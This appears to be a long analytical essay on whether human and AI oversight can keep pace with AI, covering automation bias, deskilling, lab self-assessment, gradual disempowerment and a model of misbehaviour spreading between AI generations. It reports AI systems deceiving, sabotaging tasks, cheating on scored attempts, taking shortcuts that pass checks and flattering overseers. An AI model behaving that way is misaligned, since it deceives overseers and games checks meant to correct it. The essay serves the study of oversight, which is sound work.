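Human advisers have all these faults too. Lobbyists work for clients, civil servants flatter ministers, and economists who studied under the same professor may share a mistake throughout their careers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. Ascher likewise suggests that agencies treat a model like a capable junior employee whose work always needs review.

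The comparison is fair, but two differences count against AI. A minister usually knows who pays a lobbyist and can discount the advice, whereas Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect a model's loyalty. A popular model can also give the same bad advice to every ministry in the world, while an intern's mistakes affect only one office.

Direct comparisons with experts are more useful than analogies. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had ten models rate how well 120 excerpts of documentation for AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act, and compared their ratings with those of people with legal training. Agreement was reasonably good, with the weakest model scoring 0.624 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But some models were more lenient than the experts, which is a worse mistake for a regulator than being too strict. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency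 but made it worse on the other three measures. The TASTE benchmark found that models do much worse when the question calls for judgement about research.

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that researchers could compare how well trained people and language models find errors in draft legislation. A ministry could do this with old bills whose flaws are now known, provided that the model doesn't already know about those flaws. It should record which flaws each side misses, as well as how many. If the lawyers miss 20% of the flaws and a model misses 30%, independently of the lawyers, together they miss 6%. Another model might miss only 15%, but if the lawyers also miss all of those flaws, together they miss 15%. The ministry should then choose the first model, even though it is less accurate on its own.

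## How does oversight lose its substance while its form is kept?

Lawyers can protect a ministry from flaws that a model misses only as long as they keep reading the draft bills. After the model has been right a few hundred times, they may begin to skim, and the ministry could still truthfully say that a lawyer had approved every bill.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined whether this kind of approval protects anyone. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as the scores some courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials are free to disagree with the machine, and seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". In most of the research Green reviewed, people could not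 do what these documents expect. They were bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones and often overrode the good ones. Green also thought that requiring oversight did harm by letting governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that is the influence the court was worried about.

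Green wrote before language models became common, and two works from this summer extend the criticism to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation and argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents. Samir Passi co-wrote both, so they are not independent, and neither measures how often oversight fails. Such evidence is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most studies have used artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI at work.

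### More than anyone can read

The simplest way to defeat an overseer is to produce more than they can read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person with a list of the birthplaces and a map could probably have answered the question sooner. If the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July were of similar length, one person would need about ten working weeks to read them.

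Speed adds to the problem, because an agent that waits for a person loses much of its value. An official with two hours a day to approve an agent's requests can spend six minutes on each if there are 20, but only about seven seconds on each if there are 1,000. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who face constant requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

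Requiring approval for more actions can weaken oversight, even though it looks stricter. Mitchell and colleagues would let agents do some things without asking, and have them present related actions together, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are harmless, and OpenAI might easily have included a cybersecurity test in a closed environment.

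Companies also have a commercial reason to offer overseers the wrong kind of help. Passi and Singh divide oversight into knowing what a system can do, observing what it does, controlling it, and intervening when it fails. They found that builders mostly provide ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control, because adding a confirmation button is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work. These features are of little use to overseers who can't tell when to use them.

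### Accepting the machine's answer

Even an overseer with enough time may trust the machine too much. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges. Some also had a computer that announced most of the events they needed to respond to. These students had learned that the gauges were always right and the computer was not. When the computer failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

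The computer raised the share of these events that students missed from 3% to 41%. The students could still see the gauges but checked them less often. That is sensible if an aid is nearly always right, but it becomes dangerous on the occasions when the aid is wrong.

Automation bias affects professionals too. Green reports that London police officers whose job was to check matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct at three times the real rate. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations, which many policies recommend, can make the bias worse. In some experiments, people were more willing to accept a wrong recommendation when it came with an explanation.

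A more promising remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's output. Green cites evidence that this helps, as do Mitchell and colleagues. But it takes up most of the time the machine was supposed to save, so an office would have to reserve it for important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Careless approval can also change the AI system itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and a tired overseer may approve any plan that sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training could teach the system to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next overseer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility. It is plausible, since flattering models are known to win people's trust, but nobody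 has yet shown how much the loop affects agents in real offices.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they learned to be wary of search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions that are already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to learn their faults. The second point seems more important, because people can learn when to distrust a tool if it keeps making the same mistakes, but each new model makes different ones.

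### Skills that nobody practises

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, a person still has to handle its failures but loses the practice that kept them skilled enough to do so.

A 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests how quickly this can happen. The clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In those unaided examinations, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If the whole fall was due to lost skill, doctors working unaided missed growths they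 would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients.

Losing a skill often does no harm. Few people mind that accountants have become worse at long division, because calculators don't need an accountant to catch their errors. Oversight of AI is different because the overseer is there to notice when the machine is wrong. An AI regulator whose staff have read only summaries of test results for three years may have nobody left who can read the results themselves. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about new staff, who may never acquire the skill.

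Regular practice without AI would help, and it need not be expensive. Britain's Department for Transport runs about 55 public consultations a year and estimates that its AI tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized one (*AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*, 2025). If it analysed every tenth consultation by hand, a saving of 60% would fall to 54%. The department would then always have staff who knew how to do the work, and several sets of results that the tool had not influenced.

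### Seeing only what the system shows

An overseer who depends on the system for information may approve a correct result reached by a faulty method. At the laboratory Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

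The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with different flies. A regulator has the same problem if it receives a lab's conclusion that a model is safe but not the test records. The agent's own account of its work can't replace those records, because it can be false. A record made automatically by the surrounding software is much better evidence, but someone still has to read it.

The system can also influence a decision through what it presents. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, often without realising it. The simulations by Le and colleagues suggested that an incomplete list of options can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI system offers a regulator a choice between fining a lab and warning it. The regulator may never consider taking the model off the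 market, even if they are free to choose, ask questions and take a week to decide.

### Blame without power

When an algorithm fails, the blame tends to fall on the last person who could have stopped it. Passi and Singh call these people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They are better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The companies that supplied the technology also blamed the police. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

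The officers could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, so it seems fair to hold them partly responsible. But disciplining them did not make the system's matches more accurate. The people who could have replaced the system, or forbidden arrests based on it alone, escaped most of the blame and so had less reason to do either. This arrangement appeals to managers, who can take credit when an algorithm works and blame the human overseer when it doesn't.

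The same could happen at an AI lab that makes a junior employee approve every action an agent takes. If the employee has seven seconds for each request and a target for the number of approvals, their name on the log is very weak evidence of who caused an accident. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

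The Incubator for AI, a team inside the British government, built Consult, a tool for analysing public consultations. Language models suggest a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and the tool tags each answer with the themes it mentions. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission used it in a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

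The experts' 22 hours average out to about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. In a Scottish trial of the same tool, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, found that reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check the tags on one answer. At that pace, the experts could check about 3,400 answers in 22 hours. Many of the responses to the water review also answered several questions. In its interim summary, the Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 14,756 written answers to a single question about who should set priorities.

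The experts must therefore have relied on a sample, and the final summary by the Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that the evaluation compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample of responses. A sample is adequate for identifying common concerns. Of the 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through organised campaigns, one of which gave everybody the same template, so reading every response would have involved a lot of repetition.

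The rarer a point is, the more answers someone must read to be likely to find it. If a fraction f of the answers contain the point, the chance that none of n randomly chosen answers contains it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table shows how many answers someone must read from a very large pool to have a 95% chance of seeing the point at least once.

| Share of answers that raise the point | Answers to read | Time at 23 seconds each |
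|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 23 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.9 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 19 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 191 hours |

These times are probably too short, because looking for missing themes is harder than checking tags. The Department for Transport asks its officials to read enough responses to be about 95% sure that its tool has missed no main theme, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses. At that pace, 22 hours would cover 440 to 2,200 responses, which is still plenty to find any concern that one person in 100 shares.

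Reading a sample is not adequate when a single response could matter. Suppose one engineer writes that the wall of a particular reservoir is cracking. If experts read 3,400 of 50,000 responses at random, they have a 7% chance of seeing the warning. The tool will probably have filed it under a heading such as "infrastructure", along with thousands of general complaints about leaking pipes.

The commission handled part of this problem well by having its policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups had sent outside the standard questionnaire. But if an engineer filled in the questionnaire, the tool would have processed that response along with everyone else's. About 4% of the 1,650 people who described themselves in the questionnaire, or roughly 66, said they were consultants or industry experts. Reading everything they wrote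 would have been an easy precaution.

Consult was also poor at flagging points that its list of themes left out. In the Scottish trial, people checked every answer and used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. The reviewers later decided that most of the missing points had been on the tool's original, longer list and were lost when the tool and the officials shortened it. In a later trial on disability benefits, Consult could not choose "None of the above", which reviewers chose for 4.5% of responses.

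### How good were the checks?

The government says that Consult was at least as accurate as people because it agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because it gives Consult two chances to match. A fairer figure, from the Incubator's own *Insights* page, is that reviewers left Consult's tags unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

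That is still higher than 55%, but the reviewers were correcting Consult's tags rather than tagging the responses from scratch. If two reviewers correct the same tags in different ways, each will end up closer to the tool's tags than to the other reviewer's, so the tool could score higher than a person without being better. The same objection applies to the benefits trial described in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), where all 125 reviewers saw the tool's tags first. They checked 87,738 responses, at a median of 19 seconds each, and left the tags unchanged for 73% of the main set.

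The Department for Transport tested its own tool in two ways. When people tagged the answers without seeing the tool's tags, its F1 score was 0.75. When they saw the tool's tags first and changed any they disagreed with, the score was 0.93. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the department also warns of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If anchoring explains half of the gap, it raised the tool's measured agreement with people by 0.09.

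The department nevertheless concluded that checking the tags could be optional, because its tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other on the questions where it could compare them. Makinson and colleagues' reviewers also wanted to stop checking every response, and they advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more. Each of these steps is defensible, but together they can turn a full check into a sample, and then into something an office does if it has time, with each step relying on tests in which people had already seen the machine's answer.

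For most public consultations this may not matter much, because ministers mainly want to know what large numbers of people think. An office that receives incident reports about frontier AI models is in a different position, because one report in 10,000 might be the one that matters. It could use a tool to decide which reports to read first, but people should still read every report from somebody with inside knowledge.

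### Companies that mark their own work

The Incubator for AI built Consult and wrote the evaluations of it. It published its methods and code, so outsiders can see what is wrong with the 83% figure. An AI lab that assesses its own model usually can't be so open, because publishing the details of some tests may be dangerous. Outsiders then have to take much more on trust, even though the lab has far more money at stake than the Incubator.

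Self-assessment is common because the company has the experts, the equipment and the records. A regulator that wanted to repeat the work would have to pay for all three, so it usually checks the company's documents instead. The regulator can keep all its legal powers and still see only what the company has measured and chosen to report.

In aviation, for example, American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. In 2019 *The Seattle Times* reported that new flight-control software could move the plane's tail more than four times as far as Boeing's original safety analysis had stated. The regulators had always had the power to refuse approval, but an important number in the analysis was wrong. They approved the plane, and the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

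AI regulators would also depend on the labs for information, as METR and Redwood Research did when they needed more complete data from OpenAI to investigate the July break-in. The accord the labs signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary, so its value as oversight will depend on whether anyone outside a lab can discover that the lab has broken it. If the only evidence is the lab's own report, the accord mostly relies on the lab's honesty. Amodei proposed evaluators with employee-like access, which would be a real improvement, provided they can see records the lab has not selected for them.

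AI makes this kind of dependence worse by making documents easy to produce. Suppose a safety assessment used to be 100 pages because people had to write it, and one official could read it in a few days. A lab can now produce 2,000 pages with little effort, and the official needs an AI system to summarise them. The official then signs an AI-written summary of a document that no person has read.

A regulator can avoid some of this by setting a page limit, as courts have long done for lawyers. It could require a lab to make its case in 50 pages and supply the test records separately, so that officials can look up any claim they doubt. This would let a person follow the argument, though it would not reveal a false record.

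Green proposed the more ambitious reform of overseeing the institution that wants to use an algorithm, instead of relying on whoever operates it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm was suitable and provide evidence that its human overseers could do their job. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, which nobody did in Detroit. But the explanation could become a formality, and the reform depends on the public having the time to review it and the power to reject it.

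### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that the public could lose its power over governments and companies even if no AI system tries to seize it. These institutions serve people partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they can't function without workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions that rely less on people will outcompete those that keep relying on them. As institutions need people less, they can more easily ignore what people want.

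If people do all the work in an economy and half of them go on strike, output falls by about half. If they do only a tenth of the work, the same strike reduces output by 5%, and a government could wait for it to end.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of influence in one area would spread to others. People who earn little have less influence over politics, and so less chance of getting laws passed that would restore their incomes. Elections, courts and public consultations might continue, and a minister might still sign every order, but the public would have lost much of its ability to make the minister take its views into account.

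The main objection is that none of this has to happen if AI systems do what their users want. Citizens would have AI advisers too, which could warn them of the danger and help them organise, and voters could tax the companies that own the machines. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them fairly generously because they vote in large numbers.

This is a good objection, but the vote depends on people to uphold it. If a government cancelled an election today, it would need officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI systems that obeyed the government did those jobs, it might not face that resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push institutions to rely on people less and less, even if AI served its users faithfully.

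Evidence from oil-rich countries gives some support to both sides. Oil money has helped some autocrats stay in power without having to tax or consult their citizens. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if people build them first, although Norway's government still needs Norwegian police officers and nurses, and a fully automated state would not. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* remains a forecast, because nobody has observed a state that could do without its people. Institutions may also change far more slowly than the technology.

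### What a brief check can still do

A person who reads only a small part of what an AI system produces can still affect how the rest is written. Suppose a lab's safety assessment makes 100 claims, and a regulator picks five at random and reruns the tests behind them. The regulator has a 68% chance of testing at least one false claim if 20 are false, but only a 5% chance if one is. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter a lab that would gain $10 million from a single false claim.

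Random checks are therefore a good defence against widespread dishonesty, but they need heavy penalties to deter a single well-chosen lie. They also work only if the lab can't predict which claims the regulator will test, and if the regulator repeats the tests instead of rereading the lab's description of them. They can't deter mistakes the lab doesn't know it has made.

Human approval also gives the public someone to question. A minister who approves a system can be made to explain the decision to a court or a parliament, even if a machine did all the analysis. Unlike the Detroit detective, the minister had the power to refuse the system altogether. A government that wants this benefit should therefore require a signature from whoever chose the system, as well as from whoever operates it.

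Some checks are so well designed that a few seconds are enough. One researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed was testing whether an agent could tell when a fly's leg was on the ground. He looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong, and he could see this at a glance without reading any code. The graph would miss some errors, such as labels that were one video frame late, but it would expose many of the worst mistakes.

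Overseers also do better when they have information the machine lacks. Green mentions an exception to the generally discouraging evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and staff overrode many of its errors. The algorithm worked from government records, but the staff also knew what the caller had said about the child. An AI regulator would need a comparable source of its own, such as lab employees who can contact it without asking their managers first.

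## If AI does the checking, can oversight keep pace with AI?

Lab employees can tell a regulator where to look, but AI systems produce far more than people can read, so labs and regulators will use AI to check AI. This creates a feedback loop, because people use today's AI systems to find faults in the next generation, correct those faults, and then use that generation as checkers. Good checkers leave the next generation with fewer faults and better at checking, but if they miss too much, some of the remaining faults end up in the next checkers.

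An unreliable AI checker might help to design its own replacement, because labs can use their current models to write the tests, training data and monitoring software for later ones. People could then lose the ability to notice that anything was wrong, and might even see fewer reported problems while the real number rose. Adding older models, or models from rival companies, as checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

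### Cooperative and uncooperative work

David Johnston tried to quantify this loop in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), written for the AI research group EleutherAI. The work itself used AI to study AI governance. He specified the structure and made the final judgements, while Claude and ChatGPT did the derivations, wrote the software and gathered most of the evidence.

The equations describe AI labour, meaning the work that AI systems do in building their successors. EleutherAI counts work as uncooperative if a much better audit of the same system would flag it and it tends to make successors behave in the same way. Cooperative work would pass the audit and tends to make successors behave well. EleutherAI divides the labour by task, so if a system misbehaves in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its work counts as uncooperative.

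Some uncooperative work comes from leakage, in which people or cooperative AI systems produce it by accident. For example, a developer might teach a system to exaggerate by rewarding reports that sound successful. The rest comes from self-propagation, in which uncooperative work leads to more uncooperative work.

Developers limit both by finding and correcting misbehaviour. The observed share is the proportion of misbehaviour that their tests and monitors cover. The fixed share is the smaller proportion for which they also have a working correction, such as a filter or better training data.

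Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c the cooperative share (1 − u), and h the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Let k be the leakage rate, r the rate at which uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and O the fixed share. The amount of new uncooperative work is then

U = (1 − O) × (kc + kh + ru)

The second bracket adds leakage from AI, leakage from people and self-propagation, and corrections stop a fraction O of the total. If F is all new work, the uncooperative share changes according to

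u′ = γ(U/F − u)

It rises when uncooperative work is a larger share of new work than of existing work, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

The fixed share depends on three stocks, which are problems that developers have fixed (s), problems they have found but not fixed (b), and problems their monitors can't detect (e):

O = s/(s + b + e)

These stocks change as follows, where M is new monitoring and E is new difficulty in monitoring:

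b′ = M/F − ρb − b, s′ = ρb − s, e′ = E/F − e

People and cooperative AI produce M, and developers fix known problems at rate ρ. E comes from new kinds of failure that come with more automation and that nobody has a test for, and from uncooperative AI working against detection. A rise in u therefore reduces M and increases E. This lowers O, which raises u further.

EleutherAI measures the changes against the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar. It can do this because it assumes that faster growth speeds up everything in proportion, so a fast and a slow takeoff follow the same path and differ only in their dates.

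### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% of AI work | OpenAI's monitors reported deception rates of 1.6% to 4.8%; Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated tasks |
| Observed share | 50% | Monitors caught about 30% to 90% in artificial tests; organisations detect about 43% of cyber intrusions themselves |
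| True uncooperative share | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Fixed share | 28% | On a fixed audit, misbehaviour scores for successive Claude models halve about every four months |
| Leakage | 0.062 | The rate that would account for today's 5% |
| Self-propagation | Equal for both pools | A starting assumption |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 to 1 | A judgement, with little evidence |
| Human labour | 5 times AI labour | Reported gains in productivity, heavily discounted |
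| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Between estimates from OpenAI's revenue and from computing power and better algorithms |

The evidence for the first half of the table is stronger than for the second, but still weak. The figure for cyber intrusions concerns human attackers, and DeepMind's sabotage rate fell to a fraction of a percent when the scenarios became more realistic. But models cheat more on hard problems, which are common in AI research. EleutherAI did not adjust in either direction.

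### A simpler formula

A simplification that does not appear in EleutherAI's work shows why the fixed share matters so much. Suppose that human labour is negligible, the two pools reproduce equally well, O stays constant, and developers turn all the misbehaviour they correct into cooperative work. The uncooperative share is steady when

u = (1 − O)(k(1 − u) + u)

which gives

u = (1 − O)k / (O + (1 − O)k)

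| Fixed share (O) | Leakage of 0.025 | Leakage of 0.05 | Leakage of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 31% | 47% |

The ratio of uncooperative to cooperative work in this formula is k(1 − O)/O, where k is the leakage rate and O is the share of misbehaviour that developers fix. The ratio equals the leakage rate when developers fix half of all misbehaviour, three times that rate when they fix a quarter, and nine times when they fix a tenth. Uncorrected misbehaviour survives into the next generation, where new leakage adds to it.

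With EleutherAI's figures for leakage (0.062) and the fixed share (0.28), the formula gives about 14%. Today's estimate is only 5% because people still do most of the work, so uncooperative AI has had little chance to reproduce.

The full equations give about 25%, mostly because of the feedback. As uncooperative work increases, the fixed share falls from 28% to about 19%, and using 19% in the simple formula raises its result to 21%. The rest of the difference comes from EleutherAI's assumption that 70% of the work developers intercept is lost, as when a filter discards an answer. This leaves less cooperative work, which raises the uncooperative share.

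### A gradual failure

EleutherAI calls any future with an uncooperative share above 10% high-risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, AI labour equals human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that, and passes 20% more than three and a half years later.

People hand over control gradually rather than at a single moment. The point at which AI labour overtakes human labour has no special effect, because the same rates decide the outcome before and after it. A lab could make sure everything was in good order on the day it automated its research and still lose control over time. However, the loss appears gradual partly because the rates are assumed to stay constant. If leakage rose suddenly, the failure would be sudden too.

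EleutherAI also generated alternatives to the central path by drawing seven of the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges. Of these paths, 35% stayed below the 10% line. Among those that ended above 20%, a quarter crossed 20% within about five months of AI labour equalling human labour, and another quarter took more than three years.

Fairly small changes bring the uncooperative share on the central path below 10%. Halving leakage is enough, as is making uncooperative work reproduce about 30% less effectively than cooperative work. Developers could also reach that level by monitoring about three times as much, or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. But even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

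Very high leakage would require much larger efforts. EleutherAI compared its results with AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario in which one generation of AI suddenly turns against its developers. EleutherAI represented this sudden turn as a leakage rate of 0.9. At that rate, monitoring and fixing both had to improve thirtyfold to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%.

The observed rate of misbehaviour gives some warning. If it is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%; if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. However, a low observed rate cannot prove that things are going well, because for every good future in the sample there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good one's.

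### Does misbehaviour reproduce?

These results depend heavily on treating all the misbehaviour that labs observe today as self-propagating. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true now. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund, for example, probably doesn't make the next chatbot more likely to lie. EleutherAI makes the assumption because it expects misbehaviour to spread more effectively as AI does more of the work of training AI. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

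This is a reason to measure how misbehaviour passes from one generation to the next, and not to quote the 25% as a forecast. Vaid found that agents copied a teammate's cheating, which is some evidence that misbehaviour can spread between agents. But those agents were copying what they saw in a shared record, not training a successor.

EleutherAI lists other weaknesses that could change the result in either direction. Its equations keep leakage constant, although alignment may become harder as systems become more capable. They assume that corrections never fall on innocent work, so they understate the drawbacks of heavy monitoring. They also leave out temporary bursts of misbehaviour. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary over time, the share of safe futures fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

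The assumptions about people are also very pessimistic. Human labour stays constant while AI labour keeps doubling, so people's share of the monitoring shrinks towards zero. EleutherAI reports that making people better monitors, or less prone to leakage, doesn't change the long-run outcome, but this follows almost directly from those assumptions and doesn't show that people are powerless. A board can delay a training run with very little labour, and people would make the decision to triple monitoring.

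### Fixing known faults

AI systems are already quite good at fixing faults that people know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten such faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to two days. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

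For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Each fault had three to five tests to train against, which mattered because training against only one did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their failures while the researchers could not revise their ideas, and because Chen and colleagues reported the best of roughly 150 attempts by the agents. But the agents cost about $4 an hour each and the researchers $150, so a lab could afford many more attempts by agents.

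In a further experiment, which came closer to the feedback loop, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the score is probably inflated.

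In an earlier project, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

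In EleutherAI's terms, most of this work raises the rate at which developers fix known problems. That is useful, but on the central path it can't bring the uncooperative share much below 8% unless developers also find more of the problems.

### Finding unknown ones

A harder question is whether AI can help people find faults that nobody has a test for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Much safety research consists of judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as how well a laboratory test predicts behaviour in the real world.

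Training can make this worse by removing the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaving the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a batch of research, and reviewers notice 70. Training on their corrections removes nine-tenths of those 70 but none of the other 30. The next batch contains 37 mistakes, of which reviewers notice seven. They would think the work was ten times better, but the number of mistakes would have fallen by less than two-thirds, and they would now be missing about four in five.

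Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that research papers share. Ten papers might each suggest that a system is safe but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error. But if the error leads a lab to release a dangerous system, the system may cause harm before anyone finds the mistake.

Chen and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their own experiment. A monitor running on Claude flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the cheats became a reported result. If Claude caught only half of the cheating, as EleutherAI assumes monitors do, the true rate would be nearer 5%.

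They add that some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers can test hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but far fewer when each takes a week. Progress on these failures may therefore be slower than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that audits are improving. EleutherAI compared Anthropic's published reports on its models and found that newer versions of an audit tend to give the same old model a worse score. This is consistent with newer audits finding misbehaviour that earlier ones missed. But the AI judges also changed between versions, so some of the difference may come from stricter marking. The scores for older models also show no sign of levelling off, so nobody can yet say how much misbehaviour the audits still miss.

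### How much faster is AI research?

The faster AI takes over the work, the less time people have to improve their checks. Published estimates of how quickly this is happening differ a lot, partly because they measure different things.

One measure is the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's engineers merge. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Research may have sped up by less than either figure. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR has argued that the code figure implies a plausibly more than twofold gain for researchers.

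People's own estimates also depend on the question. In May, METR (2026) reported a survey that asked 349 technical workers separately about speed and the value of their work. They reported a median threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, according to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of judging such things.

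Experiments would be better than surveys, but they are becoming hard to run. In February, METR (2026) explained that developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. An experiment that leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most will tend to underestimate AI's effect.

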